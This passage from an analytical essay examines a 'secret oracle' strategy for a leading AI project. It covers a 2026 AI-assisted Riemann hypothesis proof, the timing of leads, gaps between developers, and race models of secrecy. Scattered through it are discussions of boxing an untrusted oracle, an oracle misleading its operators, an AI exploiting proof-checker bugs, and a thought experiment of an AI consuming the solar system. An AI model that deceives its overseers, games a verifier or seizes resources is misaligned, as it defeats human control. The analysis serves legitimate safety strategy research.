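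Stopping every other project might also buy less time than planners hope. In one scenario from LessWrong, a project launches an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects. Internal pressures then force the project to choose a goal quickly for a successor that will act on its own. All the options are good except one, a formula for combining everyone's wishes that has a flaw nobody has noticed. If it wins the vote, the successor will gently persuade people to have smaller populations and shorter lives, until humanity dies out a few dozen generations later. The scenario shows only that haste can have causes other than rivals, and is little guide to how likely that is. It was written during an argument about the word "pivotal", after a commenter had objected to an earlier scenario on the grounds that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. But Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers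 as pivotal, although they might fail even at 10,000 times normal speed, when each would do about 27 years of work in a day.

Even an untrusted oracle might help Dave, because the flaw in the formula is obvious once someone explains it. But if the oracle reported finding no flaw, he would learn nothing for certain. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to the whole idea of a team setting out to shut down all the others.

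### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Alice's sample question now has an answer. In one version, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that the number of primes up to *n* stays within roughly the square root of *n* of a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that the model was unreleased and that Alpöge prompted it with patience and good judgement. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

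The checks that followed resembled Alice's verifier. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof a day later, after confirming that the code proved exactly the right statement and running several checkers on an inert copy, where malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. One used a second, independently written checker, which went through nearly 1.5 million declarations without an error.

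Bob accepted Alice's verifier on the assumption that it worked, but making a verifier that works takes some effort in practice. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. He saw no sign that this had happened. Mathematicians had withdrawn several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. Two of the checkers used by the Lean and Mathlib communities also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

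In Alice's plan, nobody reads the proof. Alpöge published his, but it is so long that few people have learned much from it yet. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has begun a readable guide, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. So most mathematicians have so far received little more than Alice's single bit, that the hypothesis is true. Even that was worth less than it would have been a few months earlier, because AI had already proved a weaker version that, according to Aaronson, carried most of the implications for number theory.

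Bob was right that knowing the Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't help Anthropic or anyone else stop a rival. The proof mattered strategically as evidence of what the machine that found it could do. In a reaction that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky wrote that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, unfortunately including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company's announcement that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that might enrich it further. If he is right, an oracle for checkable questions could extend its owners' lead through AI research, even if none of its theorems were pivotal.

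Snider drew a more hopeful conclusion. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), he agreed that AI would soon make similar leaps in AI research, but thought it lucky for safety that AIs had become superhuman at research before they could act widely on their own. The secret oracle plan depends on the same order of events, because it requires a machine that is far better at finding answers than at acting on them.

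Accounts differ on how much credit the machine deserves. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge says that he led Claude to the right starting point and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Other recent results needed less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

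The proof is much weaker evidence about the oracles that worried Bob. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, by alexvermeer and Ruby, describes an old thought experiment that may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the whole solar system into computers, killing everyone. Claude found a proof without doing anything like that, but the AI in the story is vastly more powerful and has nobody working beside it. Lean's checks also don't show what a stronger oracle would do with a question that no program can check. An AI that can't get a false theorem past Lean might still mislead its operators about which of two policies to choose.

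## How long the lead would have to last

A project with a trustworthy oracle and a good question can still fail if a rival builds a similar machine before the answers take effect. The time available is the project's lead, or how long a rival would need to match what the project can do now.

### Takeoff speed and the usual gap

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that whether one project would get far ahead of all the others depended on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the usual gap between competitors. The takeoff is AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever be far enough ahead to dominate. If the takeoff is of moderate speed, either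 outcome is possible.

To estimate the usual gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
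| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The years given for the fusion bomb don't match the 36-month gap. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that relied partly on fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. The 36-month gap fits the first Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, which was tested in November 1955.

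Bostrom concluded that gaps typically last a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The six gaps average about 26 months, but that average is a poor guide to any particular race because three of them were four months or less and the other three were at least three years.

In many of these races, spying and published information helped the second country. Bostrom expected globalisation and better surveillance to shorten such gaps but not eliminate them, since even a rival who watches the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach. He also thought a leader could get so far ahead that others could no longer use its discoveries.

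### The timing condition

The owners of an oracle have to do several things before a rival catches up. None of the early texts gives the condition as a formula, but it follows from the steps of the secret oracle plan:

*L* > *S* + *Q* + *A*

*L* is the length of the lead, counted from the day the project has a machine powerful enough to matter. *S* is the time it takes to make the machine safe to question, *Q* the time to get answers and check them, and *A* the time to act on them. The window is *L* − *S*, the part of the lead that remains once the machine is safe to question.

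Yudkowsky's 2017 memo gives figures for the first two. He expected any project to spend at least a year with a system that could destroy the world if someone removed its safeguards, but that the project couldn't yet trust with even a minimal act to stop the next project. He wanted a lead of more than a year over less cautious competitors and considered two years adequate. If the safety work takes one year, a two-year lead leaves a window of 12 months, and a one-year lead leaves none.

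The memo has no figures for *Q* and *A*, so the values in the next table are illustrative. Suppose the project needs the one-megabyte chip design from the earlier example. Its engineers take a month to check the design and six months to make the chips in an existing plant and use them. The safety work takes 12 months, and the lead is 24 months.

| Speed of the answer channel | Time to receive and check the design | Total time needed | Compared with a 24-month lead |
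|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a minute | 1.2 months | 19.2 months | 4.8 months to spare |
| 100 bits a minute | 2.8 months | 20.8 months | 3.2 months to spare |
| 10 bits a minute | 19.3 months | 37.3 months | 13.3 months too late |
| 1 bit a minute | about 15 years | almost 17 years | almost 15 years too late |

The operators need about 37 bits a minute, or roughly three words, to finish just in time. If the channel is limited to less than that, the plan fails even if everything else goes well.

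Confinement can also save time, because a project that trusts its box can begin questioning a machine it doesn't yet trust. If a strong box cut the safety work from 12 months to three, the operators could manage with a channel of about 13 bits a minute, though the slow channel would use up the nine months saved. An interactive proof would avoid the slow channel, but writing the exact specification takes time too.

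The formula treats the steps as a strict sequence, which is a little pessimistic. A project could do some of its safety work before the machine is powerful, or prepare laboratories and factories before it knows exactly what to build. But the example is optimistic in allowing six months for *A*, which would be far too short if the chip needed a new kind of plant. The lead could also shrink during the safety work. Yudkowsky remarked that capability often trades off against transparency, so a project that insists on understanding its system will tend to advance more slowly than a careless one. If the leading project's closure or security fails, a rival may not need to catch up through its own research.

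Safety work takes the most time, so it is the most tempting step to cut. With a 12-month lead and the fastest channel, the project could finish in time only if it made the machine safe in less than five months. Nobody can be sure how long the lead is, and a project that fears a rival may start its machine too early.

Yudkowsky raised this danger in September 2021, in a chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. By then he thought the next group might arrive three months to two years after the first. He imagined DeepMind getting there first and somebody else about a year later. Within two years, Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code would start to follow. He also thought that even two years would be too short to make a sufficiently powerful system safe without a "miracle", meaning some development he could not foresee.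 If so, *S* alone is longer than *L*, and faster answers would not help.

### Whether a gradual takeoff could still produce a winner

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that a single machine would pull ahead. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that AI improves through research and development, which consists of many separate tasks that developers can automate one by one. The result would be a growing collection of AI services, including services that create new ones. Progress could become very fast without any one system rewriting itself. By the time anyone built a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would probably already have superintelligent services of every kind.

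In such a world, an oracle would give its owners few answers that nobody else could get. They might hold a lead in some services, but rivals could use other services to respond. However, Drexler was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about how much caution would slow a project. He thought people could guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop without slowing it down. If so, a careful project would lose less of its lead.

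In her reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace wrote that most of the improvement early in a takeoff comes from the rest of the world, until the system takes over at the crossover. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities changed rapidly.

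Bostrom replied that a takeoff can be gradual for most of its length and still end abruptly. He described a project that needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later and moves at the same pace. When the first project finishes, the rival is only halfway through its takeoff and three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable the other project.

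The simple growth model in his book shows how large the difference can become. If *t* is the number of months since the crossover, and capability at the crossover counts as 1, the model gives:

capability = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* = 2^(*t*/18 − 1)

Before the crossover, a six-month lead makes the first system only about 26% more capable than the second. A year after the crossover, the first system is at 3.8 and the second at 1.7. Just before month 18, the first reaches 1,000 while the second, still six months behind, is at 3.8, which makes the leader about 260 times as capable.

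But its lead is still six months. The rival is on the same curve and will reach 1,000 six months later unless someone stops it. The timing condition therefore applies to a gradual takeoff too, and a huge gap in capability helps only if it makes the other steps faster. A far more capable oracle might suggest an act that takes two weeks instead of six months, but it can do less to shorten the time people need to check its advice or build what it recommends.

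A long lead can also end without producing dominance, as the 49-month American nuclear monopoly did. In Grace's group, JoshuaFox thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more weapons. Another participant, Lumifer, answered that the Soviet Union had recovered in 1941 and 1942 from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Neither case is much evidence about an oracle's answers, but both suggest that *A* includes the time opponents can hold out or refuse.

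### Gaps between developers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now measure how far apart AI developers are. The research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158, so the best models gained about a point a month.

The leading American laboratories were very close. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it three weeks later. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models. Google passed them two weeks later, and OpenAI was ahead again two weeks after that. By late May, the best scores were 159.4 for OpenAI, 156.6 for Google, 156.2 for Anthropic and 155.1 for Meta. At a rate of one point a month, the fourth-ranked company was about four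 months behind the first. But the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order is in doubt.

Epoch AI measures how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last day on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher score. In an earlier analysis that ran to October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months.

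To compare countries, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The results are similar to those for open-weight models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students sitting an exam. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

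*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the difficulty of the question. CAISI estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the best Chinese and American models over time. It used a similar method to assess a later Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
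| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched, CAISI | June 2026 | about 6 months |

All the averages are shorter than the year that Yudkowsky allowed for safety work alone. If a project had an eight-month lead and needed the illustrative 1.2 months to get answers and six to act on them, it would have less than a month to make its oracle safe. A leading American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, so the project might have no time for safety work.

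Estimates of the lead depend heavily on the test used. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind, not eight. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

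Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, produced a similar disagreement. In Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 also tied Sol in the Arena text ranking. But government testers in Britain and the United States found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Whether K3 had closed the gap therefore depends on which ability matters for a given plan.

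Some widely reported figures give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is state-owned, but the larger problem is that percentages don't measure the gap in time. When two models both approach full marks, the difference between their scores shrinks even if the weaker one is still many months behind on harder work. In late November, however, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

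### Unreleased models and faster research

These measurements mostly cover models that people outside the company can use. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models. For example, its list includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind but has no score for it.

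Whether the real gap is larger or smaller than the public one depends on how long each developer waits before releasing a model:

gap between internal models = public gap + leader's delay − rival's delay

Suppose the public gap is four months. If both developers keep a new model to themselves for three months, the internal gap is also four months. If the leader waits six months and the rival waits one, the internal gap is nine months. If the apparent leader releases each model immediately while the rival waits six months, the rival is two months ahead.

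Something like this happened in cryptography. In 1976 and 1978, academics discovered two of the most important ideas for sending secret messages without a shared key. It later emerged that cryptographers working for the British government had known both since the early 1970s. Anyone who relied on publications would have thought the academics were first.

Outsiders sometimes learn something about a restricted model's abilities. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, and it scored 80% on PortBench. Anthropic's public model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On this test, Anthropic's restricted model was far ahead of its own public model but only slightly ahead of OpenAI's.

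A developer could use a hidden model to speed up its own AI research, which might widen the gap further. But the lead in the timing condition is the time a rival needs to catch up, and that also depends on how fast the rival works. Let *G* be the initial gap, measured in months of progress at the old speed. Let the leader now work at *a* times that speed and the rival at *b* times. After *t* months, the lead is:

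*L* = (*G* + (*a* − *b*)*t*) ÷ *b*

The table starts with a gap of six months and shows the lead after half a year of faster research.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the old speed | unchanged | 18 months |
| 3 times the old speed | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 times the old speed | 2.5 times | 3.6 months |
| 2 times the old speed | 2 times | 3 months |

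If only the leader speeds up, its lead soon grows to most of the two years that Yudkowsky considered adequate. If everyone speeds up, the lead measured in months shrinks, even though the leader may be as far ahead in capability as before. The third row roughly follows Sytsma's assumption that a leader keeps only about a quarter of the acceleration for itself. At those speeds, the lead would take 18 months to return to six months. A safety test or a new factory might still take as long as it does now.

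Bostrom's crossover would make the first row more likely, because it concentrates the acceleration in one system. Drexler's services would make the other rows more likely, since many developers could automate their research at the same time. The published gaps do not clearly support either picture. Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models rose only from three months to four, and the two figures cover periods of very different length. Ahmed attributes the threatened setback in China to chips and distillation rather than to AI-driven research in America. If a company's hidden model had begun to speed up its research, the company's lead in these figures might not grow until it released something.

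## Why secrecy seemed essential

A rival that copies the leader's work can catch up much faster than one that has to repeat the research. Early writers therefore expected a project with a decisive machine to keep secrets, though they did not all have the same secrets in mind. The owners of an oracle could hide four things:

- that the oracle exists
- how it works, including its code and the ideas behind it
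- what the operators ask it
- what it answers

A project can keep some of these secrets without the others. A company might advertise its oracle and guard only the code. A government might conceal the machine but release one of its answers, such as a new drug, and credit human chemists. An answer such as a chip design starts to leak as soon as anyone uses it, because competitors can buy the chip and take it apart, while the code can stay secret on the project's own computers for years.

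### Theft, attack, dangerous knowledge and surprise

Yudkowsky was most worried about theft. In his 2017 memo, he estimated that if a project's insights leaked, others could build an unsafe system with a tenth of the labour. If the original work took 500 researcher-years, for example, 50 people could produce a careless version in one year. He therefore called for research closure as well as security against theft.

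This is a reason to hide how the oracle works only if most of the difficulty lies in finding the ideas and the ideas are compact enough to steal. If the main obstacle is the cost of enormous computers, stealing the ideas isn't enough to build an oracle.

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that outsiders who knew about an oracle and felt threatened by it might attack the project or hurry to build their own. They therefore advised designers to forgo questions that would give them power "unless the OAI [oracle AI] is entirely secret". If they are right, then without secrecy the owners would have to give up the questions that the plan depends on, and perhaps publish their questions in advance to prove they had done so.

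The danger of attack is greatest if outsiders have the time and the means to respond. Writers on AI policy now discuss such means openly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two works on how the United States and China might sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

Some of an oracle's answers would be dangerous to share even if the project had no rivals. In 2011, Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information may be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, or only a general idea of where to look. A project therefore has reason to hide its oracle's answers and sometimes its own questions, since a question about an unknown route to a weapon could reveal that the route is worth exploring. This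 argument assumes that causing harm is easier than defending against it and that nobody else is about to make the same discovery.

Finally, a project that intends to stop its rivals may need to surprise them. If they hear of the plan, they can move their computers, ask a government for protection or speed up their own work. To surprise them, the project must hide its intentions, which its questions to the oracle might reveal, and perhaps the oracle as well. This secrecy is needed only until the plan succeeds, whereas the recipe for a deadly germ stays dangerous.

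| Reason for secrecy | What the project should hide | What the reason assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | How the oracle works | The ideas are the hard part, and thieves would skip the safety work |
| Attack or imitation | That the oracle exists, or else any questions that would bring power | Outsiders feel threatened and can do something about it |
| Dangerous knowledge | The answers, and some of the questions | Harm is easier than defence, and others won't soon find the same thing |
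| Surprise | The questions, and perhaps the oracle's existence | Rivals could resist if they had a warning |

A project that wants to use an oracle's dangerous answers against its rivals has all of these reasons for secrecy, so it tends to hide everything. A company that only wants to sell a better product has a strong reason to hide its code but little reason to hide the rest.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

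Secrecy might also make the other projects more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race in which teams can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score builds the first AI:

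score = *c* − *s*

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill usually decides the race when *µ* is large, but a team can easily win by skimping on safety when *µ* is small. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

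Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. The result depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, neither has a reason to cut corners on safety, and there is no disaster. Lowering safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.005, but it also reduces the team's chance of success by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway. At full safety, the gain and the loss cancel out.

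**Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team now knows it is weak and tries to make up for it by taking risks. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 and 1. If the stronger team chose a safety of 0.8, the weaker one could win with any safety below 0.3, and it would, because losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.5, the gap between their capabilities. It then wins, but has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The stronger team can choose full safety and still be sure of winning only if the gap is at least 1, and in three quarters of races it is smaller. Across all races, the average risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

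Knowledge raises the risk here because it lets teams judge when reducing safety would give them an advantage. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including the many in which a little extra speed would make no difference.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
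|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

The owners of a working oracle know what they have, so the last two columns matter most for the plan. When two teams are bitter enemies, secrecy lowers the risk, and it helps most when skill is important. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, teams will take large risks if the two best are close in capability.

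In the third row, secrecy makes the race more dangerous. These teams mind less if a rival succeeds, so a leader who can see that it is modestly ahead knows it has room for some safety precautions. With five teams, secrecy hardly matters. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a far larger effect than secrecy has.

Some experimental evidence suggests that teams cut corners when they know they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' positions in the race and their opponents' behaviour affected how much risk they took. These findings came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered predictions, and the paper left the effects of transparency for later work.

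The 2013 model only partly supports the secret oracle plan. It covers secrecy about how advanced a team is, which is closest to hiding whether an oracle exists, and it gives no reason to hide questions or answers. Every team in the model also follows the same secrecy rules, so the model doesn't describe one hidden project among several open ones. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond if another team slows down.

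### Races in which rivals can respond

Transparency looks much better when rivals can react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each step forward adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it disappears once both have stopped.

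If the firms can see each other perfectly, they both stop development at a certain level of risk. Suppose another month of development carries a 2% risk of disaster but would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm will continue. Once the monthly risk reaches about 3%, the firm prefers to stop if its rival will stop too, and it does so because it knows the rival will see it stop and do the same.

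Secrecy can break this chain. In the second version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and until then it can't tell whether the rival is still working. A firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster while its rival goes on. If the average delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If delays are short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

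In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the most capable AI is ahead of that research. The firms could avoid all risk by both keeping pace with safety research. But each is tempted to race ahead, because its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

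They then supposed that a firm can hide each new model for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that secretly starts to race can build up a lead before its rival notices and starts to race too, and it gains more if the delay is longer. The table shows the longest delay at which both firms would still keep to the safe pace, using the profit figures from one of their examples and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety. In one unit of time, a racing firm can increase its profits about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

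| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest delay that still allows a safe pace |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none, because firms prefer to race |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units |
| 1 or more | any delay |

Hidden models do the most damage when the danger is moderate, because the firms race anyway when it is low, and each would rather be safe when it is high enough, even though the other might be cheating.

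These results conflict with the 2013 model mainly because the firms can respond. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the older model is static, so the problem of seeing whether a rival has stopped can't arise. Unlike the project in the secret oracle plan, their firms compete for profits indefinitely and neither can win outright. A project that expects a decisive advantage has more to gain from a hidden lead than these formulas account for, so it would be even harder to persuade to slow down. A project that has already given up on cooperation may think it matters little that secrecy damages cooperation.

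### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom treated secrecy as a trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He was mainly concerned that openness would leave competitors closer together in the final stage of a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in their computers and data, so more of them will be near the front.

A close race makes it harder to be careful. Bostrom imagined a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. In a close race, a team that spends those six months may lose the lead to a less careful one. A safe AI might also run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a project with a large lead could accept that handicap, even for a while.

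Openness makes it less likely that a small group will take all the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone has AI, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". Bostrom agreed that it would have this effect, but worried that a world with many powerful AIs would be bad at solving problems that require everyone to cooperate. For example, a destructive microorganism might become cheap to engineer and far too expensive to protect against. With many independent developers, someone would probably release it eventually.

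He also used a simple model to show who gains from secrecy. Suppose an AI requires five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each within some period. A team of ten then has about a 65% chance of finding each.

| | Lone researcher | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| All development is secret, so each needs to find all five ideas | 0.001% | 12% |
| Others have published four of the ideas | 10% | 65% |

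The large team is about 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher if everyone works in secret, but only 6.5 times as likely if four of the ideas are public. So a small secret laboratory has its best chance if it reads everything that others publish and publishes nothing itself, which works only as long as the others keep publishing.

Bostrom reached a different conclusion about each kind of openness. The last column loosely matches his categories to the secrets of an oracle project.

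| Kind of openness | Bostrom's verdict | Nearest secret |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Mostly good early on, but dangerous near the end of the race | How the oracle works |
| Safety techniques | Good, as long as they reveal little else | Part of how it works |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since society can prepare but the race may get worse | That it exists |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | What the operators intend to ask |

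His worry that openness about capabilities might make the race worse came partly from the 2013 model. Such openness would also help a government see exactly when and where to step in if it wanted to take over a leading project. Whether that is a benefit or a threat depends on whether one trusts the government or the project more.

These conclusions give only limited support to the secret oracle plan. They favour hiding the method, and only when advanced AI is close. They count against hiding a project's aims, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to rush. Bostrom saw a flaw in publishing now and closing later, which is that a project free to close whenever it likes hasn't committed to sharing anything in the future. Starting out closed may keep more options available, since a project can publish its secrets later but can't undo publication.

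### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI itself adopted a limited form of secrecy. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI wasn't building an oracle, and it didn't hide that the research existed. It publicly described the themes of the work and advertised for engineers.

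One reason for secrecy was that nobody could predict where MIRI's ideas would lead. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people understand and direct a powerful AI, and the same concepts might help others build one. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar AI safety idea would be harmless to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can recognise a picture of a cat, though it can't do this by itself. Ideas like that might speed up dangerous AI, and it could take five or ten years to find out.

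The other reasons had more to do with getting work done. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private. They could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's early results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions about electromagnetism. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell turned those intuitions into a few equations.

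He expected the costs to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to hire people, raise money, get useful criticism and work with researchers elsewhere. If the organization released a result late, others would have less time to build on it and might have wasted effort finding it themselves. Overall, though, he expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

At the end of 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, and MIRI's leaders began to look for more promising ones. In a shorter notice, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the 2017 directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to continue. MIRI still published some work that year, including Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames*. In a later account of its history, MIRI described the next several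 years as a time of reorienting and exploring other options.

This is weak evidence about secrecy. The ideas might have failed just as badly in public, and Soares had called them speculative from the start. But if outside critics could have found the flaws sooner, the policy made that harder. Nobody outside MIRI can judge this without seeing the work. A successful secret project would have the same difficulty showing that secrecy had helped.

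The reasoning about unpredictable ideas applies more strongly to an oracle's answers. MIRI's staff at least understood how they had arrived at their results. Operators who receive a new theory from a machine may have no idea what else follows from it, so they might have to treat nearly every answer as dangerous until they study it.

### When others suspect a secret

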